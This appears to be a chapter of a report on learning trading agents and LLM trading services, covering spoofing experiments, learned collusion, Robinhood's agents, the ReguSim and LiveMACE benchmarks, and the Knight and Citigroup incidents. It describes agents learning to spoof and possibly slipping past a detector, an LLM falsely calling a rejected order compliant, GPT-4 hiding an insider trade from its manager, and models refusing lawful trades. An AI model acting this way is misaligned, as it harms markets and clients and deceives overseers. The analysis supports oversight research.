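In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained an agent by trial and error and then tried to stop it from spoofing. The simulated market contained about a thousand traders that followed simple rules, plus ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. The agent's reward was its profit in dollars, minus a small cost for every message it sent to the exchange. It could buy at the market price, place a buy order slightly below it, refresh or cancel its orders, sell what it owned, or do nothing.

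Byrd trained a neural network to detect spoofing, using sequences of twenty actions by a hand-coded spoofer and by honest traders. On data held back for testing, the detector missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 honest ones. It then scored the learning agents' behaviour from 0 to 1.

After ten simulated days of training, an unrestricted agent had a detector score of 0.755. With orders of 1,500 shares, it earned about $121,000 a day, compared with about $89,000 for the hand-coded spoofer. Most of this money came from the fast traders who relied on the order book.

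Byrd tried two ways to discourage spoofing during learning. Reward shaping reduces the reward for closing a profitable position by the detector's score:

new reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 therefore counts as only $100. Action reranking reduces the agent's estimate of each action's value in the same way before it chooses. If the agent estimates the value of cancelling its orders at 2 and of doing nothing at 1, it cancels 73% of the time under Byrd's selection rule. If the detector then gives cancelling a score of 0.9 and doing nothing a score of 0, the estimate for cancelling falls to 0.2 and the agent cancels 31% of the time.

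The table shows average results per simulated day, with orders of 2,500 shares for the agents that could spoof:

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Result of the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot place waiting orders or cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

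Agents trained with either method earned about a third of the unrestricted agent's profit and avoided its rare but very large losses, which probably occurred when someone traded against its spoofing orders. Byrd concludes that the agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

The last column gives some reason for doubt. The corrected agents still earned about fifty times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and the order-book traders lost nearly fifty times as much. The corrected agents may have found an honest use for waiting orders, or a milder form of manipulation that was absent from the detector's training data, which came from a single hand-coded spoofer. Byrd acknowledges that the method can prevent only what the detector can detect.

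The formula for action reranking also has a flaw when an action's estimate is negative. Multiplying the estimate by a number below 1 moves it closer to zero, so a warning from the detector makes the action more likely.

The safest agent in the table has the fewest actions available, but it earns less than 1% of the unrestricted agent's profit. Few firms would voluntarily give up that much profit. Some of it is also legitimate, because a real market maker has to place waiting orders and cancel them when prices move.

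### Why a legal test of intent fits badly

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The regulator that enforces the Act has said reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd infers that a system that learns to spoof by accident may not break this law.

Honest and dishonest human traders both cancel many orders. In the Nasdaq data, traders placed about 7.0 orders per second to buy Apple shares when the book was balanced, and cancelled about 6.0. Intent separates honest from dishonest traders reasonably well, and prosecutors can look for messages or testimony that reveal it. In 2020 the regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases, including one with a record settlement of $920 million.

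A learned strategy offers no such evidence. In García Arenas's model, every limit order that has not traded expires after one step, so any plan to cancel applies equally to the market-making system's honest and misleading orders. Sometimes the strategy does better if the large misleading order trades, and the system quickly resells the shares it bought while the order book is still tilted in its favour. García Arenas counts this as manipulation but not as spoofing, because the system benefits when the misleading order trades. Other traders see the same misleading signal whether or not the system benefits from that trade.

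A court could instead look for intent in the developers. In the benchmark example, the developer included the contract in the reward and so supplied the motive for manipulation, even if nobody foresaw the method. The market maker's developer chose only a profit measure and a risk penalty, which thousands of honest developers also use, so a court could not infer intent from those choices without implicating nearly everyone who builds such agents.

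Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require a set of detectors for harmful behaviour, which a firm could use to prove it made an honest effort. García Arenas's conditions could serve a similar purpose, since a firm can check them before trading starts. The firm would estimate how the order book affects the chance of a trade, then check whether its chosen c falls in the dangerous range. EU rules already require firms to test that their algorithms do not behave in unintended ways.

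If a test shows that a system spoofs and the firm runs it anyway, the firm can no longer call the behaviour an accident. This gives firms a reason not to test, which is a good argument for making the tests compulsory.

A legislator could prohibit orders that mislead the market, regardless of intent. This would cover learned manipulation, but it would also threaten honest traders who place large orders that happen to unbalance the order book and then change their minds. Applying such a rule would require examining whole sequences of orders and who profits from them.

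### Speculators that learn to hold back

A single learning agent can manipulate a market, but several agents can also adapt to each other. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas simulated two market makers whose algorithms learned while trading in the same market. The two came to coordinate, and one or both profited from the other's spoofing sequences.

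In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) study speculators who have private information about an asset's value. The latest version, from July 2025, first works out in theory when such speculators could collude, then replaces them with reinforcement learners. According to Yang's (2025) discussion slides of the same title, the learners use Q-learning in a repeated and generalised version of Albert Kyle's 1985 trading model. In Kyle's model, informed speculators trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and the price responds to the total of both groups' orders.

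Each learner maximises the sum of its current profit and discounted future profit. Its reward has no term for the other speculators, and the learners can't communicate. They still earn higher profits than they would under competition.

An invented example shows what they have to gain. Two speculators learn that a share trading at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and each speculator pays the final price for all its shares.

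| Behaviour | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 each |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Holding back is better for both, but each can earn $2,250 more by breaking ranks. Something has to stop them from doing so.

An October 2023 version of the paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji describes two ways this can happen. In the first, which later versions call a price-trigger strategy, the speculators learn to punish each other. If the price reaches $107.50 instead of $106, the speculator that held back can infer that the other did not, and starts competing. Both then earn $16,000 per round instead of $18,000. If competition lasts forever after a single breach, a speculator loses more than it gains by breaching when its discount factor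 is above about 0.53. A modeller who sets a high discount factor so that the system plans ahead also makes this kind of collusion possible.

Price triggers work only when noise is low. If noise traders typically move the price by $0.20, a price of $107.50 stands out. If they typically move it by $5, noise alone could explain a high price, and speculators that punished every high price would compete most of the time.

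The second route to collusion, biased learning, can still work when noise is high because it doesn't require punishment. Suppose one speculator buys 3,000 shares and a second is choosing between 3,000 and 4,000. Buying 3,000 would earn the second speculator $18,000 on average, and buying 4,000 would earn it $20,000. Its profit estimates start at these averages and ignore later rewards. It buys 4,000 twice, and each time noise traders push the price up by an extra $3, so it earns only $8,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for 4,000 falls to $18,800 and then to $17,720. This is below its estimate for 3,000, so it now favors the smaller order, and it won't correct this mistake unless it tries the larger one again.

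A lucky streak does less lasting harm, because the system keeps buying 4,000 and later results bring the estimate back down. The same bad luck also loses more money on a large order than on a small one. These errors therefore tend to make the system cautious, and if all the speculators use similar algorithms, they all become cautious together. Unlike the first route, which requires a fairly sophisticated response to a rival's behaviour, this one is a mistake that is profitable when all the speculators make it.

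Both hurt other investors. In the example, the price should rise by $12, but it rises by $8 when the speculators compete and by only $6 when they hold back. Prices then reflect less of what informed traders know, and Dou and colleagues conclude that the collusion harms competition and market efficiency.

Collusion may also reduce liquidity, as it does in Kyle's original one-period model. When two speculators in that model act as one instead of competing, the price reflects half of their information rather than two thirds. Each share bought also moves the price about 6% more, so noise traders pay more to trade.

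### How much depends on the training

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the term "collusion" for this behaviour. Brown counts 322 uses of "collusion" and related words in 44 pages, and asks how there can be a secret agreement when, according to the abstract, there is no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair objection to the word, and it may also decide cases under laws that require an agreement. But a seller who receives $106 instead of $108 still loses $2, whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

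A more serious doubt is whether such results would hold outside the simulation. Yang asks what the algorithms do at convergence, meaning after learning has stabilised. Q-learning can need a very large number of rounds to converge, and a real market may change long before then. The results also depend on the learning settings. In the example of biased learning, a learning rate of 0.01 would have left the estimate for 4,000 shares at about $19,760 after the same two bad rounds, and the speculator would have kept competing.

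Long training is cheap in a simulator like the one RBC built for Aiden, so a strategy could become cautious before it reaches a real market. This is most plausible for collusion that arises from biased learning, because each firm's system can become cautious separately, especially if many firms buy from the same supplier. Collusion through price triggers is less plausible, because a system would have to learn how its actual rivals respond, and rival firms don't train their systems in the same simulator.

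People in real firms also choose learning rates and discount factors, so a result that depends on them is no less real. But because of that dependence, these simulations can't show how common collusion is in practice. Dou and colleagues' claim that the two mechanisms are robust applies to their simulated market.

The objection is weaker against the findings on manipulation. Byrd's agent learned to spoof in ten simulated days, and García Arenas analysed the best strategy directly, so his result doesn't depend on training settings. Both results depend more on whether other traders would keep reacting to misleading orders once many algorithms placed them.

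### Repairing one agent's reward

A firm can do a lot to limit manipulation even if no other firm does the same. It can keep benchmark contracts out of the reward, raise the inventory penalty, or remove actions the system does not need. With any of these changes, though, the firm may lose profit to a less careful rival.

Collusion is different because the reward contains no obvious error. Each speculator maximises its own trading profit, which is what its owner wants. Suppose the example has three speculators instead of two. The price would be $106 if all three held back and $109 if all three competed. If one firm trained its system always to buy the competitive amount of 3,000 shares while the other two continued to hold back together, the price would be $107.50, so changing one system would remove only half of the distortion. To train its system this way, the firm would also have to know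 how many rivals it has and how strongly orders move the price.

An audit of one system can miss such effects. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) studies markets in which a formula sets the price, as in many cryptocurrency exchanges, and defines each type of trader by its reward. Herd-followers receive a bonus for buying after a rise and selling after a fall. Aldridge compares a market full of them with one full of traders who do the opposite. Both markets have the same volatility, turnover and share of falling periods. But when the traders move the price about as much as news does, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the herd-followers' market and 1.2 in the other.

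In this model, a herd-follower never loses for more than two periods in a row, because it sells after every fall. An auditor who examined its results would see that its losses end quickly, even though its selling prolongs the fall for everyone else.

Aldridge also finds that profit-seeking traders who join such a market do better by following the herd than by trading against it, and that no uniform trading fee changes this. Market makers who earn the gap between buying and selling prices stabilise the market until the herd grows too large, when they all leave at once. In the model, paying market makers a rebate makes the market stable under a wider range of conditions, and charging a fee to the traders who take their quotes drives away those who follow the herd. The rebate and the fee are decisions for whoever runs the market, and a trading firm could not introduce either by changing its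 own system's reward.

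## Language-model trading agents: objectives written in words

Researchers wrote the reward for every learning agent in the simulated markets as a formula. Customers of the trading app Robinhood can now type an aim in ordinary words and let a large language model choose the trades. They have a more direct say in the objective than the clients of RBC or Schwab, but a sentence specifies much less than a formula. Where the client's instructions don't cover a decision, the result depends on the company that trained the model and the people who built the agent around it.

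### From a reward to a prompt

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model without the client's involvement. The developer first trains it to predict text, then rewards it for answers that people or other models rate highly, or that pass an automatic check. Most of these rewards are unrelated to managing a portfolio.

When the agent runs, software assembles a prompt containing the client's aim, instructions from the agent's developer, descriptions of the available tools, and data about prices and the account. The model responds with text, which can include a command to look up a price or place an order. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model ends the round.

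A new aim written by the client takes effect at the agent's next decision because it does not alter the network, whereas a new reward would require retraining.

A reward formula gives every outcome a score, though the score may be wrong, while an instruction to "grow my savings without too much risk" leaves open whether a possible gain of 15% justifies a possible loss of 10%, over what period, and which savings count. The model has to settle these questions. Before an auditor can check the result against the mandate, as Tavakoli and colleagues do, somebody has to write the mandate as a formula.

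### What Robinhood's customers decide

In May 2026 Robinhood opened its platform to outside AI agents (Robinhood, 2026). A customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT, opens a separate account for it and deposits money there. The Information reported more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, and in September Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers, about 0.5% of its 27.7 million, had opened one.

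The agents use Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or nearly 200 times per account. Most of this is probably research. Of the ten tools described in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, seven look up information, one simulates an order and returns warnings, and two place or cancel orders. Customers mostly treat the accounts as experiments, according to The Information, and some set agents against each other to see which does best.

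The September announcement also introduced agents that run inside Robinhood's own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The two services divide the choices differently:

| Choice | Outside agent | Robinhood's in-app agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any that can connect to the platform | One of the models Robinhood offers |
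| Aim | The customer types it | The customer types it |
| Money the agent can trade | Only what is in its own account | Only what is in its own account |
| Approval of each trade | Depends on what the customer has told the agent | A setting, on by default, which the customer can turn off |

The separate account constrains the agent however its instructions are worded. At launch, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held, so a customer who deposited $2,000 could lose at most $2,000. The comparison site Finder now lists options and crypto among the assets agents can trade. Robinhood restricts reading much less than trading. An outside agent can see the positions, balances and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts.

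Approval is a less reliable safeguard with outside agents. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to act without approval. Whether the agent asks first may depend on how the model interprets a sentence in its prompt. A setting that blocks every order until the customer approves it is safer, because it still works when the model misreads an instruction.

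When approval is on, the service is what IOSCO calls human-in-the-loop. When approval is off, the customer is notified of each trade too late to veto it. The customer can still disconnect an outside agent with one tap, but only after noticing a problem. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would repeat a standing instruction around the clock.

Robinhood holds customers responsible for every trade their agents make, and says it does not control, supervise or audit outside agents. If a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned that agents may go beyond what a user intended.

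### Precise instructions that are still ambiguous

One of Robinhood's sample instructions for an agent is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in one day. Suppose the price opens 2% lower and stays there, and the agent checks it every ten minutes during a trading day of six and a half hours. If the agent treats the fall as a single event, it spends $100, but if it treats every check as a new occasion to buy, it buys 39 times and spends $3,900.

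A programmer would have to decide this before the code could run, but a language model decides it without necessarily telling the customer and could decide differently the next day.

A legal article on Mondaq works through a more serious case. An executive tells an agent to keep her employer's shares below 25% of her investment portfolio. The portfolio is worth £1 million, of which £250,000 is in those shares, so she is right at the limit. She then moves £200,000 of cash to an account that the agent doesn't monitor. The shares now make up 31.25% of the £800,000 that the agent can see, so it sells some:

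sale = employer shares − 25% × measured portfolio = £250,000 − £200,000 = £50,000

This assumes that the proceeds stay in the portfolio. The transfer made the executive no poorer and no more dependent on her employer, yet the agent has cut the shares to 20% of her total wealth. The measured portfolio was a proxy for that wealth. When the shares are at their limit, every £4 that leaves the portfolio triggers the sale of £1 of shares.

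On a platform like Robinhood's, the result could also depend on where the cash went. The agent would still see cash moved to another account on the platform, but not cash moved to an outside bank. If the employer's shares were in the customer's main account, the agent could see that they exceeded 25% but couldn't sell them.

The transfer may be innocent. But if the executive knows that next week's results will be bad and moves the cash to trigger a sale, she may have used inside information under UK law, even though she never typed "sell" and the agent followed its old instruction exactly. An ordinary program with the same 25% rule would create the same problem.

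### An instruction to be prudent

The article contrasts this with an instruction to manage the exposure to her employer "prudently", taking account of her tax position, her need for cash and the rest of her portfolio. Under this instruction, no particular transfer triggers a sale of a known size. If the model has information showing that the cash is still hers, it might sell nothing. It might sell slowly to reduce tax, or sell more than £50,000 because holding a quarter of her wealth in one company already looks imprudent.

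The mean-variance formula gives an idea of the range. Suppose the shares return 3.6% a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 30%, and the rest of the £1 million stays in cash. The right holding is then £200,000 with a risk aversion of 1, £100,000 with 2, and £50,000 with 4. All three could be called prudent, and the instruction gives no basis for choosing between them.

The vaguer instruction makes it harder to force a sale by moving cash, but it also makes the agent harder to check. If the agent sells £150,000 of shares a week before bad results, the executive can't point to a rule that required the sale. UK rules can allow a trade that fulfils an obligation from before she had inside information, but an instruction she was free to change or withdraw may not count as an obligation.

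Inside information could also reach the agent directly. A finance director's AI assistant at work might have access to board papers and forecasts. If it shares memory or stored files with the director's personal investment agent, that information could influence the agent's trades, even if the two are separate products.

A client can keep the 25% figure and remove much of the ambiguity by listing the accounts that count towards it and stating what should happen after a transfer. Typing an aim this way is less convenient, and she still has to think of the cases in advance.

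### ReguSim: changing the aim while the rules stay the same

In a commercial service, it is hard to tell whether a bad trade came from the client's instructions or from the model. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions in a simulated market. They gave each model $100,000 and one stock to trade over ten days, with three decisions a day. The price drifted up about 0.1% a day, apart from a jump of roughly 15% on day four and a similar fall on day seven.

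The researchers told the model to pursue one of three aims: risk-adjusted returns within the rules, maximum profit, or profit while avoiding detection. They also told it that its trading style was conservative or aggressive. Software checked every order against one of five rulebooks and blocked any that failed. Three of the rulebooks were loosely based on US, mainland Chinese and Hong Kong rules. The aims, styles and rulebooks made 30 combinations, and the researchers planned five sessions of each for three of the models.

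| Model | Orders rejected | Rejected, conservative style | Rejected, aggressive style | Decisions that led to a trade | Sessions with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 3.2% | 14.6% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 9.2% | 13.7% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 9.0% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

A fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed too few sessions for a comparable average, and Kimi finished only 77% of its own.

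All three models had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit than when told to seek risk-adjusted returns within the rules. Telling them to avoid detection had no consistent effect. The price paths differed between the aims, so these comparisons don't prove that the wording caused the differences. The comparison between the two styles has the same limitation, though the gaps are large for Astra and Kimi.

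Astra's rejection rate is low partly because it placed no orders in some sessions, and those sessions count as having no rejections. Without them, the rates are about 15% for Astra, 13% for Claude Fable and 23% for Kimi. Astra then looks slightly worse than Claude Fable at keeping its orders within the rules.

Models can state a rule correctly and still break it. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the price had risen by 15.4%, above the 10% daily limit in the Chinese rulebook. It then described an order to sell 900 shares at that price as compliant and submitted it, but the software rejected it. A client who read only the explanation would have seen the correct rule and a false claim that the order complied with it.

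In 2023, Apollo Research showed that GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure in a simulation, would trade on an inside tip and then hide the reason from its manager. ReguSim includes no inside tip, so it doesn't test whether newer models would do the same. But even explicitly telling them to avoid detection did not consistently make them break more trading rules.

### A second model as the approver

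Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could approve or reject another model's orders. They took 128 rejected and 128 accepted orders from the earlier DeepSeek sessions and hid the software's decisions. When Claude Fable saw the order, the account and the rules, it wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 rejected orders. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it wrongly accepted 19. An instruction to explicitly check each rule reduced this to 2. Claude Fable rejected none of the 128 accepted orders in any of these conditions.

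The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models. The experiment included no human approvers, but a customer who sees a fluent explanation next to an "approve" button might react as Claude Fable did. It would be sensible to show the customer the order and the relevant limits before the agent's reasons.

Language models were also mediocre at spotting market manipulation in trading records. The best of the four scored 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 900 labelled examples, scored 89 on the same records. When the researchers replaced account names that hinted at a trader's role with neutral ones, the language models' scores fell by 8 to 18 points.

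### LiveMACE: system limits, client rules and client preferences

ReguSim's rules come from the market. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added rules from the client and told the models which take priority. System limits come first, including a cap on any single order of 20% of the account and a halt to trading after a 5% loss in one day. The client's hard rules come next, including a limit on how much of the account may be in one asset. The client's preferences come last, such as keeping 5% to 15% of the account in cash.

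Five models traded at live prices, but with no real money, for about 30 days from 13 April 2026. They could trade six cryptocurrencies and seventeen US shares, and made decisions every four hours. A program checked their decisions against the rules, and another language model graded how well they had identified the rules and handled conflicts.

| Model | Hard-rule pass rate | Overall rule score | Score for explaining the rules | Return |
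|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.882 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.877 | 0.847 | 0.623 | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.834 | 0.751 | 0.775 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.682 | 0.634 | 0.677 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.511 | 4.4% |

DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, so a client who looked only at profit would not notice that GPT-5.4 broke the hard rules far more often. The models' explanations are also an imperfect guide to how well they follow the rules, since DeepSeek followed them much better than it explained them, and some of its reasoning relied on wrong portfolio figures.

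The limit on a single asset caused repeated failures, especially for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max. The models often identified the rule but miscalculated the position they would have after the trade. For example, in a hypothetical $10,000 account with a 25% limit, an agent that holds $2,200 of Bitcoin and buys another $500 ends up with 27%. If it checks only the new order, it calculates 5% and places the order.

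This is essentially the calculation in the employer-share example, and ordinary software does it reliably. A platform could let clients enter such limits as numbers and block any order that breaks them, leaving the model to interpret only the instructions that can't be entered as numbers. The LiveMACE rules provide for blocking orders that break system limits on leverage and order size.

The client's preferences are harder to enforce because they can conflict. One is to spread any change of more than 10% of the account over several decisions, and another is to avoid trades smaller than 10%. An agent can't satisfy both when increasing a position by 15% of the account, because splitting the trade leaves at least one piece below 10%.

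A third preference penalises the agent for doing nothing at two or more decisions in a row. The agent makes 180 decisions over 30 days, so without an accepted reason for not trading, it would need at least 90 trades to avoid the penalty. If each trade is 10% of the account and costs 0.15% of the amount traded, the client pays about 1.35% of the account in a month. That cost is large compared with returns of 3% to 6%, and a client who asked for "active engagement" may not have expected it.

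In the prompt, the researchers also called profit the agent's "primary mission" and instructed the agent to put profit ahead of the client's preferences when the two conflicted. The hard rules still ranked above profit. In a commercial service, the agent's builder could add a similar instruction, and the client might never see it.

### Attitudes to risk that the client never chose

A developer can give a model an attitude to investment risk without thinking about investment. If raters prefer answers about money that mention possible losses, and the developer rewards those answers, the trained model may later keep more cash for a client who asked only for growth. Conversely, a model rewarded for completing tasks may place trades when it would be better to wait.

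The same instruction can lead to different losses depending on the model. Suppose two customers each give an agent $10,000 and ask it to grow their savings over ten years. One model puts 50% into a stock fund and the other puts in 90%. If stocks fall by 30%, the first customer loses $1,500 and the second loses $2,700.

In Robinhood's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev said that models unfamiliar with trading sometimes "fight you" and express reluctance to trade, so customers have to work hard to get what they want. This is an executive's anecdote, but ReguSim's results are consistent with it. Across the same 30 combinations of aim, style and rulebook, Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions and Claude Fable in 10.7%. Such a large gap probably comes from the models rather than the instructions.

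The number of trades is only a rough guide to risk, because an agent can trade often in small amounts or put everything into one purchase. ReguSim also can't distinguish caution from poor understanding of the task. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after a particular training stage, with the same instructions and prices.

Tenev said that Robinhood is working on the models' reluctance. That work is reasonable if a model refuses a lawful order that the customer clearly wants. But record trading volumes helped raise Robinhood's revenue that quarter, so the company has an interest in agents that trade more, much as Schwab had an interest in cash. A customer who let the agent decide how much to trade could not tell whose preference the amount reflected.

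Choosing a model is thus partly choosing how much risk to take, although customers may choose for other reasons, such as price. Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026. Customers could compare models by giving each the same imaginary account and instruction, then checking how much it invests. They would have to repeat the comparison after every update, because a new version may respond differently to the same instruction.

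The software around the model also matters. Zhao and colleagues ran four of the models both as single agents and as teams in which a manager delegated work to specialised agents. For all four models, the team's largest fall from a peak was greater than the single agent's, by 0.25 to 2.85 percentage points. When the researchers gave single agents a memory for trading lessons, the average size of the worst losses fell for all five models. The agents wrote these lessons themselves, so part of the strategy was in words that neither the client nor the developer had chosen.

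### What the trials leave open

In both experiments the agents traded without moving prices. ReguSim fills every accepted order in full at the current price, and LiveMACE used simulated accounts. Neither can show what happens when thousands of customers give similar instructions to the same few models, which then produce similar orders. The herd-followers in Aldridge's model suggest that this could matter even if each agent behaves well when tested alone.

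A month of trading is also weak evidence of skill. During the rule-following test in LiveMACE, pairs of models swapped places 19 times in the ranking by return, against 8 times in the ranking by rule score. Suppose one agent is better than another by one percentage point a month, while luck moves the gap between their returns by about four points in a typical month. The average gap would take about 64 months to reach twice its standard error, and the developers would probably have replaced both models long before then.

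Agents may also behave differently when they are told that their trades are real. Zhao and colleagues told their basic agents that the trading was simulated, but described the rule-following agents' trading tool as executing real trades. The experiment was not designed to measure the effect of this difference.

Both experiments can score compliance only because the researchers set exact limits, such as a cash share of 5% to 15%. Neither tests whether an agent does what a client means by "prudently". To test that, researchers would have to show clients the resulting portfolios, including how they perform in a bad year, and ask whether these are what they wanted.

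## Knight Capital and Citigroup: people trying to stop a live trading system

Like Robinhood's customers, professionals can stop a trading system only once they notice a problem. Staff at Knight Capital in 2012 took about 45 minutes to stop a system that was sending unwanted orders to stock exchanges, and a Citigroup trader in 2022 took 14 minutes. Neither system had learned its strategy. Knight's ran code that programmers had written years earlier, and Citigroup's carried out an order that the trader had entered incorrectly.

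### Knight: one missed server

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, took in large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A router that splits a parent order into child orders has to stop sending them once they add up to the parent order. An old function called Power Peg did this with a running count of the shares traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the count to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete.

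In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, where a "yes" would still switch on Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

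When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending child orders without counting what it had already traded. If a customer wanted 100 shares and the server bought 100 shares a thousand times, the customer would get 100 and Knight would own the other 99,900. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to trades in more than 397 million shares.

| Time | What staff could see | What they could do | What would have acted sooner |
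|---|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | Nothing unusual, unless they compared the servers | Install the code on the eighth server | An automatic check that all the servers run the same code |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Repair the server before the market opened | A rule that keeps the router offline until somebody clears the error |
| Just after 9:30 | A huge position building up in one account | Disconnect the router, though they had no guidance on when to do so | The account's $2 million limit, if it had blocked new orders |
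| The rest of the 45 minutes | Orders still going out for no clear reason | Disconnect the router; they tried to repair it while it was trading | A comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router |

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC thought that monitoring them properly, or having a second technician check the installation, could have prevented the episode.

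The $2 million limit applied to an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others. At the average pace, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit within the first second, before any person could have reacted. Staff had to rely on a screen that did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already used one for some of one trading group's strategies when they breached a profit-and-loss limit.

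During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. Going back to an earlier version failed here because the orders had changed along with the code, though it is often a sensible response to a faulty update. If staff had disconnected the router first, removing the code would not have lost any money.

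Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. After stopping the router, the firm still had to get rid of $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems needed better limits. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for the events of August 2012. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

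### Citigroup: $58 million becomes $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

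The trader did check the size. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the price feed was down for the field that should have shown the basket's value. The software used a price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

| Time | What people could see | What they could do | What would have acted sooner |
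|---|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | The misleading −58,000,000, with the true value elsewhere on the screen | The trader could correct the order | A hard limit on the value of a whole basket |
| 08:56 | 711 warnings, 18 of them visible, then a box with a total of about $196 billion | The trader could cancel everything or continue | The same limit, or one based on each stock's usual trading volume |
| 08:56:40 | 284 alerts about large orders, on a monitoring desk's screen | The desk could warn the trader | Automatic suspension of such orders |
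| The next few minutes | Falling European share prices | The desk phoned colleagues and read the news | Suspension after a price move of 5% instead of 15% |
| 09:07 | An $800 million bet on falling prices, where the trader expected a $1.075 billion bet on rising ones | The trader could cancel, and succeeded at 09:10:30 after several attempts | A limit on the desk's total position that blocks new orders |

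Citigroup's order screen had hard blocks, which cancel an order, and soft blocks, which a trader can override. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion, and the trading system rejected another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that aimed for the volume-weighted average price. Further controls suspended $163 billion of this while the algorithm was trading. By the time the trader cancelled the rest, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

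The loss could have been far larger, but the algorithm spread its sales over the whole day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received. Spreading trades out, which Knight's router did not do, gives people time to notice a mistake. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% while the algorithm was trading.

### Why 711 warnings failed to stop the order

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks and 646 soft blocks in the list of warnings. Reading them all at one second per line would have taken almost 12 minutes. The software let the trader override all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling through the list. The most useful warning, at the bottom, should have given the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it said only that the software could not find that value.

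A shorter list might not have stopped the trader, who clicked "OK" on the next box even though it showed the total of $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The trader was a human in the loop, in IOSCO's terms, and approved the order twice.

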